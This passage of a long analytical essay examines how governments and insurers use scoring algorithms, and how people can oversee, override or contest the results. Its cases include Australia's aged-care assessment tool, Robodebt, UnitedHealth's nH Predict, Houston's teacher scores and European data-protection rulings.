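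### Making the value choices visible

Mulligan and Bamberger call for "political visibility", which means that the agency tells the public that a value choice exists, what the options are and why it chose the one it did. Publishing the source code would not be enough for them. Someone who reads the code may find a threshold of 0.8 without realising that it sets the balance between missed frauds and wrongful flags.

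Their main model for the necessary expertise was a pair of federal technology teams, the US Digital Service and 18F, which lent engineers and designers to other agencies. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service and closed 18F. Agencies could still hire or share experts in other ways.

Mulligan and Bamberger also want agencies to publish impact assessments and let people experiment with simulations. People who might get little from a fairness formula could move a slider and see which defendants a court would then release. They also propose "contestable design", which here mainly concerns the officials who use a system rather than the people it affects. Staff would have to set important values themselves instead of accepting a hidden default, see how the model used sensitive facts such as gender, and record any disagreement with its results. HunchLab,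 another policing program, already lets each community decide how much weight to give a murder compared with a burglary.

The American system for allocating donated organs shows that a government can make such choices openly. Congress and doctors recognised from the start that deciding who gets a kidney is both a technical and a political matter. Expert committees work out the policies, the government publishes significant proposals, and anyone can read which factors the allocation formulas use and how much each one counts. People still disagree about the weights. Organ allocation had an advantage because everyone could see that it was rationing, whereas a fraud score is easier to mistake for a neutral fact.

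### Are people any easier to inspect?

Those who favour algorithms reply that this is a high standard for software, since human decisions rarely meet it. Officials may not know why they distrusted an applicant, or may hide the reason. They are also inconsistent. A senior judge told the sociologist Angèle Christin that the same judge could decide the same case quite differently two weeks later, and considered this to be justice.

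*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, gives the most developed version of this argument. An investigator can rerun a model with only the applicant's race changed, but can't do the same with a hiring manager's decision. The investigator can also check what the model predicts, which records it learned from and how the results change with a different target. The study of the care programme, which Mullainathan later co-wrote, is probably the best evidence for the argument. The researchers traced the bias to one decision, tested alternatives and helped the manufacturer reduce it. Finding and correcting a similar bias in the judgement of thousands of doctors would be much harder.

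The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that existing American law can accommodate machine learning. They think an agency can justify using a model by disclosing its purpose and general design and showing that it works as intended, without explaining every calculation. Courts already accept results from instruments on similar terms. An inspector who fines a company for storing chilled food at too high a temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works.

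The comparison works for a thermometer because everyone agrees it should measure temperature. The care programme's software would have passed a similar test because it predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients. An inspector has to examine whether cost was the right thing to predict, and needs data on illness as well as cost to see what difference that choice makes.

The advantage that Kleinberg and colleagues describe is real, but it depends on access. They call for rules requiring organisations to keep a model's training data and other components and allow them to be examined. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, scores and target, along with the patients' later health records. They described this as a rare opportunity because companies usually keep large-scale algorithms secret. Loomis and the courts had access to much less.

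Someone also has to be responsible for checking how a model performs. The hospital in the study had both the scores and the health records, but it took a research project to compare them. Wisconsin had received a report that stressed the need to test COMPAS on local offenders, but the state had not done so when Loomis was sentenced.

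## Is a human who can overrule the system enough?

After Loomis's appeal, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Many governments likewise let software advise on serious decisions if a person can reject the advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight, and found that they assume people are able to provide that oversight, which nobody had properly checked.

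### What the policies ask of people

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a result, such as a judge's decision on whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Twenty of the 41 documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions if they would be affected legally or in a similarly significant way. Other policies stress that officials must be free to depart from the software's advice. The strictest require "meaningful" human involvement, as Washington State does when public agencies use face recognition in high-impact decisions.

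Policies that require human oversight are attractive because judges, social workers and benefits officers have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. Software seems to offer consistency, and the official can make exceptions. But an agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every result. Stricter policies help only if officials can tell when the software's advice is wrong.

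### How people use a computer's advice

According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably perform any of the oversight tasks that the policies give them. They accept bad advice and reject good advice. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. Their predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were. They also let the score raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for White defendants.

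Later experiments have also found strong deference. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters with their own jobs at stake, so the figure may not apply in a real personnel office.

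Experienced officials don't always defer to an algorithm. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment before setting bail. The assessments did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judges' decisions, but the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges.

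*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides the best evidence for human review. A technical fault had caused a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show its staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the caller's allegations and the family's records.

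*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, helps to explain the mixed results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. An override is therefore more likely to help if the official knows something relevant that the software doesn't.

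### Blame and Green's alternative

Green also objects that human oversight makes it easier to adopt bad systems. An agency can answer doubts about a product's accuracy by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the decision is wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame that person, usually a junior employee who did not choose the software.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable for them. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, fits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even with a person overseeing it. If the agency planned to rely on human review, it would need evidence that the review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then have to publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm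 until the public had reviewed and approved it.

This is a demanding test, and an agency could object that nobody required such evidence for the unaided judgement of its staff. Public approval doesn't guarantee a good system, since voters may care little about the people it affects. But the written justification would at least force the agency to find out how well the system works before people depend on it. Australia introduced its new system for funding home care without first finding this out.

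### From an interview to a funding level

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for help that lets older people stay in their homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that includes 11 established clinical tests. One algorithm uses the answers to set a funding level, and another sets the applicant's priority in the queue.

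Internal papers released as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe the three layers of the funding algorithm. It starts with what the person can do without help. It then accounts for how well their needs are already met, for instance by a spouse who cooks. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support. The result is one of eight funding levels, a place in a separate home support programme, or a refusal.

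Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 is worth A$78,106, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, which is only partly accurate. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the third, which consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that give each factor a weight. In October 2025 an official in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but nobody could have calculated a result from the rules alone.

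It is also questionable whether the algorithm predicts the right thing. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best way to build such a tool is to record what care people need, provide it, and see how they fare. Australia instead had experts estimate how much support a person with given answers would need. The algorithm can match the experts' estimates closely and still be wrong if those estimates were wrong, as with the essay-grading program that imitated teachers' marks. The article found no public evidence that anyone had compared the estimates with what later happened to people.

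### How assessors lost the override

The department trialled the questionnaire for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry, which mainly reviewed whether the data could support a classification system that worked alongside human funding decisions. Taylor Fry did not examine whether the system would be good enough to replace the human decision-maker, and advised that it was prudent to run such a system for a time before it affected anyone's funding. It also noted that fewer than 3% of participants had taken the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because few people met the criteria for them.

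Lauren Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* recounts that early guidance promised assessors an override. The government had decided against one during the 2024–25 Budget process, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing sent out a new manual that let assessors override the tool only to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care. They could not, for example, move someone from level 3 to level 4.

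The official who approves an application, called an assessment delegate, legally makes the decision. But the department reads the rules as requiring the delegate to approve whatever level the algorithm produces. A law against "solely" automated decisions might not cover this arrangement, because one person conducts the interview and another signs the approval.

The department prepared answers for its managers to use when they called the organisations that employ assessors. If asked how anyone would know that the algorithm's results were correct once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement, managers were to say that it was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments" and that the department would monitor it. Taylor Fry had reviewed those assessments on the understanding that a person might still make the final decision.

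When newspapers later reported wrong results, the department blamed the assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Assessors can cause a wrong result by entering a wrong answer, but unlike the staff in Green's warning about blame, they could not reject the software's advice. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told reporters of feeling "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

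### What happened to people who objected

People have 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department to review their funding level. Liao reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of the 2024–25 financial year under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
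| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not reported | 65 |

Of the 224 decisions that reviewers either affirmed or changed, they changed 132, or 59%. Those changes made up 22% of all finalised requests. Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong decision, and many people with wrong decisions never ask. According to the Hindustan Times article, applicants often don't know the reasoning behind their score. The number of withdrawals is also hard to interpret, since people may have given up, died or received a new assessment.

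A reviewer who applies the same rules to the same answers should get the same level, so many of the changes presumably came from correcting the answers. Those corrections would not help a person whose answers were right but whose level was too low.

### The case for removing discretion

The government argues that the algorithm should be binding so that people with similar needs get the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Many organisations carry out the assessments, under five-year government contracts worth A$1.5 billion, and their staff would inevitably use an override differently. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, has said the previous system misallocated A$4 billion. A critique of the algorithm in Aged Care Insite accepted that this "may well be true".

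A fixed budget strengthens the argument, because a more generous level for one applicant can then mean a longer wait for another. Assessors meet the applicant but not the people waiting, so they would probably raise levels more often than lower them. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. The trade-off was less strict in the last financial year, when the government underspent by A$1.4 billion, according to one member of parliament. Rae blamed a lack of capacity among care providers.

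A binding algorithm also guarantees less consistency than it appears to. It gives the same level for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers about the same person. An assessor who thinks a level is too low also has a reason to change the answers, much as Colorado's caseworkers entered false data to get around wrong rules. If that happens, officials are still using discretion, but nobody can see it in the records.

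### The Ombudsman's report

In September 2025, shortly before the programme began, the Commonwealth Ombudsman used a man's complaint about his visas in *What if the computer is wrong?* to argue that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation into the aged care tool in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October.

Anderson found that the department administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report confirmed that assessors have no legal authority to replace the algorithm's decisions, even when they think a result is clinically inappropriate. The public could not find out how answers lead to results, and Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". The department released information about the funding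 algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

The department defended the algorithm by citing its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the report also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed, which weakened the government's argument about consistency. Anderson said a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Anderson also said the department had not understood the legal framework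 it created.

The investigation collected individual complaints, but it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one of these complaints, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. Such a case can reveal a serious fault in the priority rules, but not how common the fault is.

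The most prominent of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Others were to strengthen audits and explain more clearly how to seek a review. Anderson also wanted a full review of the assessment legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, and thought the system's weaknesses justified an independent clinical evaluation. A Senate committee examining the programme has also recommended changing the law to allow overrides, according to Head Topics.

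The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides. It pointed to a narrower process for complex cases, in which assessors refer a doubtful result to the department. Anderson doubted that this would be enough. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the algorithms set funding and priority, and has promised to publish the report and table it in parliament in the first half of 2027.

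Parliament had already put pressure on the government. In June the government announced a faster assessment route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly rated their cases as less urgent than they were. It also began a three-month review of the tool, but Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that the review did not cover overrides. The Senate then passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor Party opposed it. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would entitle people assessed since November 2025 to a reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. In August the Senate backed a motion to abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026).

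### What an override can correct

Green, who doubts that overrides protect people, and the Ombudsman, who asked for one, disagree less than it appears. Green objects to using an override to justify adopting a system that nobody has shown to work, but does not want governments to depend on algorithms alone either. The Ombudsman was dealing with a system that already determined people's care, and recommended the override together with audits, better explanations and a review of the rules.

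An override is useful when an official knows something about a person that the system missed. Suppose an assessor visits a widower who can cook, wash and dress, and whose answers put him at level 3. His daughter mentions that he has twice left the gas on overnight, which the questionnaire has nowhere to record. The assessor can see that he needs more supervision than level 3 would pay for and so, like the hotline staff in Allegheny County, has a specific reason to doubt the result. Rosa's caseworker also had one, and could have used an override to take the lung disease into account.

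Suppose the algorithm gives too little weight to memory loss in every case. Each assessor sees only some of the results, and many would not recognise the pattern. Applicants whose assessor was confident enough to overrule the algorithm would get a higher level, and others with the same condition would not. The department would have to change the weight to help everyone, including people who never complained. In the hospital care programme, doctors' case-by-case judgement did little to correct the bias, and changing the model's target did much more.

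An override also can't supply money or care workers. If too few places are available, giving one person higher priority moves someone else down the queue.

But overrides can help an agency find faults in the system. If assessors across the country kept raising the levels of people with memory loss, the department would have good reason to check that weight. For this to work, assessors would have to record their reasons, and someone would have to look for patterns in them. In November 2025 the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor overrides, but its purpose was to correct organisations whose assessors used them too freely. Requiring written reasons and having a second clinician check a sample would also address part of the government's concern about inconsistency, without making every result binding.

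Nobody knows whether an override would make funding levels more accurate overall, because nobody has compared the assessors' judgements with the algorithm's results. To make that comparison, the independent review could ask several clinicians to assess the same people separately, without seeing the algorithm's results, and then follow how those people fare. If the clinicians' funding levels differed from one another as much as from the algorithm's, the government's case for a common rule would be stronger. If the clinicians agreed with one another and usually chose a higher level than the algorithm's, the department would need to change the algorithm, and an override would help only the people whose assessors used it.

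## What does a person need to contest an automated decision?

If officials can't or don't overrule a system, the person affected has to challenge the result. They need to find out that software was involved, learn the reasons for the decision, get enough of the data and logic to check those reasons, and reach a reviewer with the power to change the result. If the fault is in the system rather than in one person's file, someone also has to correct it for everyone else. People with good cases have got stuck at each of these steps.

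### Finding out that software was involved

Many older Americans get their public health insurance, Medicare, through private "Medicare Advantage" plans. In November 2023 the families of two dead policyholders sued the largest health insurer, UnitedHealth, over a program called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* reported that, according to the complaint, the program compares each patient with a database of six million others and predicts a discharge date. One of the policyholders, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken a leg and an ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his nursing-home care, and he paid about $150,000 to stay until he died a year later.

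The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the program's estimates, and told them not to show its reports to patients or doctors. If so, a patient could be denied coverage without learning that an estimate existed. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes these decisions. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only its medical directors do, and that staff use the tool to suggest and plan care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

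Most people who receive a refusal never challenge it. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* describes a complaint alleging that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal and that about 90% of appealed denials are reversed. The second figure covers only appealed denials, although it appears in headlines as a "90% error rate".

The appeal rate is much higher in official figures, though still low. In June 2026 the US health department's inspector general published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For every 1,000 requests, there were 120 denials, about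 22 appeals and about 21 reversals, so nobody appealed about 98 of the denials. With a reversal rate this high, it is hard to believe that nearly all of those 98 were correct, even though many of the patients may have had weaker cases than those who appealed.

The reversal rate was 97% for naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that created nH Predict. The figures don't prove the allegations about the program, because they concern admissions, whereas Lokken's insurer cut off care that had already begun. They also don't distinguish decisions made by software from those made by people.

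### Getting the reasons

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to set disabled people's hours of home care. Calo and Citron report that nearly half the recipients were worse off. Colin Lecher's 2018 article in The Verge, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved.

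Claimants' lawyers took the agency to court and questioned its officials, the algorithm's designers and the software vendor. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners admitted that they had missed errors the claimants had uncovered, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them. Lecher reports that one error was the vendor's use of a version of the algorithm that did not account properly for diabetes. In another, the vendor had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect results and, in most cases, cut their hours.

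A right to reasons only works if the organization using the system can trace its own results. In Arkansas, the agency didn't know the reasons for its decisions, so a better letter would not have helped the people affected. Finding the reasons took a lawsuit with expert witnesses, which few people who lose some hours of care can arrange for themselves.

In May 2018, an Arkansas state judge stopped the agency from using the algorithm because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the change. Citron argues that software tends to bypass the safeguard of public notice. The ruling applied only in Arkansas, and Calo and Citron wrote in 2020 that New York was still using the algorithm.

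### Checking a score

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by EVAAS, a program that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. It compares the progress of the teacher's pupils with the state average and divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest band. For example, a teacher whose pupils made 4 points less progress than average would get −2.1 with a standard error of 1.9, but −1.9 with a standard error of 2.1. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective.

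Nine teachers and their union sued the school district in 2014. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little teachers could do to check their scores. The school district gave them a general description of the scoring method and a list of the pupils linked to them. The software company, SAS, kept the code secret even from the school district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, but still could not reproduce the scores.

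Even a teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district told teachers that a correction would require it to pay for a new analysis of all its schools, which could change every other teacher's score. Each teacher's score therefore depended on the accuracy of everyone else's data, which no teacher could see.

Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. An appeal court held that the controllers should have had a chance to test the samples themselves, and that being able to question the laboratory's director was no substitute. Smith applied the same reasoning to the teachers and refused to dismiss their claim that the district had denied them due process.

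The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that EVAAS measured good teaching too unreliably for its use to be rational. Smith wrote that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts accepted that the scores had some connection with pupils' progress in tests. People with a right to check their scores can therefore find a wrong calculation but still have no way to challenge the choice of what the scores measure.

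Education Week (2017) reported that the district settled the case before trial in October 2017, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the use of such scores for dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The settlement came too late for 12 members whom the union had identified as losing long-term contracts over low scores. All of them had resigned, retired or moved to other jobs without a dismissal hearing.

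### Reaching a reviewer whose decision lasts

Medicare patients can appeal a refusal through four levels, starting with an independent review organisation and ending at the Medicare Appeals Council. They normally have to complete all four before they can sue. None of the people suing UnitedHealth had completed them. They alleged that whenever a patient won an appeal, the company immediately issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that neared the last level, so that nobody received the final decision needed for a lawsuit.

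In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeals process. At that stage he had to treat their allegations as true, and if they were, further appeals were futile. An independent reviewer could overturn a denial but could not prevent later ones.

Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they were based on. The two that survived concern UnitedHealth's contracts, in which the company told customers that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. An insurer that had not promised this might have had those claims dismissed too.

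In March 2026 the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. The company can withhold the program's source code, rules, data and medical guidelines. The families may find out what UnitedHealth wanted from the program but, as in Houston, still be unable to recalculate a patient's estimate.

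No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. The plaintiffs also want to represent other policyholders, and the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission. The case is due to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may slip, because on 1 September the court extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

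### How Robodebt created debts

Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, people appealed and won, but the government kept using the same method against others.

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight. Robodebt compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with the totals employers had sent to the tax office. If the figures differed, Centrelink asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If they did not reply or could no longer find their payslips, the software spread the employer's total evenly across the fortnights of employment and recalculated their benefits using that average.

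Take an invented benefit that pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. Tom earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. He then loses the job, has no income from January to June, and correctly receives 13 payments of A$500, or A$6,500. His employer's record shows A$26,000 for the whole year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, his benefit would have been

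500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The software calculates that Tom was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and raises a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

Averaging annual income gives the right fortnightly figure for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits work irregularly. An annual total can't show what a person earned in a given fortnight, so it could not prove a debt under the law. The automated scheme also made recipients disprove debts that the government should have had to prove. Before the scheme, officials looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, often by contacting employers. At its peak, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

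Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's decision approving a class action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021). The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation under the settlement, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

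### Why successful appeals did not stop it

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average did not prove that a person owed a debt. Other tribunal members reached the same conclusion. But the tribunal's first level heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so a person with an identical debt had no way of finding Carney's reasoning. The decisions also could not bind officials in other cases.

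The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which publishes its decisions. Instead, it accepted its losses, cancelled or recalculated the debts in question, and kept averaging everyone else's income. This cost little as long as few people appealed. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, so the government had reason to expect the rulings.

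The government nearly avoided a court ruling in the same way. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019, officials recalculated her debt and dropped it, which left the court little to decide. Legal aid lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized to pay a supposed debt. Officials again found that almost nothing was owed, but the case continued because Amato was also claiming interest on the refund. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and eight days later it conceded in court that Amato's debt was invalid. It announced the refunds in May 2020, more than three years after Carney's first ruling.

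The Commonwealth Ombudsman had investigated the scheme long before then. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients, but did not say whether averaging was lawful. Ministers and officials cited the report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. In June 2017, a Senate committee called for the scheme to be suspended, but the government continued it.

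The tribunal did its job in each case, but nobody was responsible for counting its rulings and asking why the government kept losing for the same reason. An agency could itself record why appeals succeed and suspend a method when the same fault recurs, but an agency that wants to keep the method has a motive not to look. The Royal Commission's proposals included a public body to monitor automated decisions. Publishing the first-level decisions, with names removed, would have been a simpler first step, and would have let Amato's lawyers or the Ombudsman see the pattern in 2017.

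### What European law adds

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

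Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made these rights harder to avoid. The *SCHUFA* case (2023) began when a German bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency disclosed the score and a rough outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have been stuck, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency claimed it had not decided anything.

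In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A formula alone would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The agency could instead explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

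Rosa, the applicant for a heating grant, could have learned from that kind of explanation that she would have reached the cut-off with an income mark of 0.6 instead of 0.5. But the explanation takes the weights as given, so she would not have learned that other defensible weights also led to a grant.

The rights also apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which leaves a large gap. *SCHUFA* narrows the gap for scores that lenders nearly always follow. But a court still has to find out how an organisation uses a score in practice, and an applicant who has been refused once can't easily show that.

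Lawmakers have been loosening these rules or proposing to. In November 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, but people would keep the right to human review and to contest the result. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU, but passed a law in 2025 that allows most fully automated decisions if people can still challenge them. The law keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

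### The case for a right to contest

The United States has no general right to contest automated decisions. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for one in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They want this individual right as well as the checks of whole systems on which American proposals for regulating AI had concentrated. They base it on the traditional reasons for due process. A challenge can correct mistakes that only the affected person can notice, and it treats that person as someone the decision-maker owes an answer.

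What a person needs depends largely on how the legislature designs the right to contest. Kaminski and Urban distinguish laws that specify each step of a challenge from laws that set a general standard. They also distinguish laws that only provide a procedure from those that also define what the person is entitled to. The European right is a general standard and gives little detail on how an organisation must handle a challenge or when the challenger should win.

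American credit-card law gives customers 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within 90, and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The law also limits what a customer owes for unauthorised charges to $50, so both sides know what counts as a good claim. Many automated decisions lack such a clear test. It is harder for a reviewer to establish whether a job applicant deserved an interview than whether a customer made a payment.

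In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, Waldman (2019) doubts that procedural rights will work at all. He argues that companies use procedures to serve their own interests, and can comply with every formal requirement while their systems stay as harmful as before. He wants the law to set substantive requirements, such as equality, and wants independent experts to test whether systems meet them.

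Robodebt supports much of this argument. Australia had a tribunal that ruled correctly, and the government continued the scheme despite the rulings. But an individual's challenge did end the scheme, after an Ombudsman and a Senate committee had failed to. Amato's case had a wider effect than the tribunal rulings because it led to a public court order on a point that applied to everyone. The right to contest that Kaminski and Urban propose would be more useful if a successful challenge required the deployer to check for the same fault in other people's cases.

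### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Governments and companies object that people who know how a system works will game it. How serious this is depends on what people would have to change to get a better result. If a lender tells an applicant that an overdue bill lowered their score and the applicant pays it, the lender gets what it wanted. American lenders have had to give refused applicants the main reasons since the 1970s, and they still use credit scores. The objection is stronger for fraud detection. A dishonest shop owner who learned that sales in whole-dollar amounts looked suspicious could change the prices. An agency can deal with this by telling an accused owner which sales it is questioning and showing its full list of warning signs only to a reviewer, in confidence.

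Trade secrets raise a similar problem, and judges have handled it in different ways. In Houston, Smith let the company keep its secrets and put the burden on the district. If a public agency can't give people due process while keeping a program secret, it has to stop using the program for those decisions. That ruling doesn't bind private lenders, because the constitutional right applies to governments. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required the company to submit the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the secret against the person's rights. It also ruled out national laws that, as a general rule, deny access to protect trade secrets.

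The objection about cost is partly right, since a full hearing with experts would be absurd for a small refund or an easily reversed decision. Article 22 sensibly covers only significant decisions. But as Calo and Citron point out, weighing the cost of examining a program against a single claim leaves out everyone else the program affects. Spending thousands of dollars on experts would have made little sense just to correct Tammy Dobbs's hours, but the same work exposed an error that affected hundreds of people.

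## What can an independent auditor find out, and with what access?

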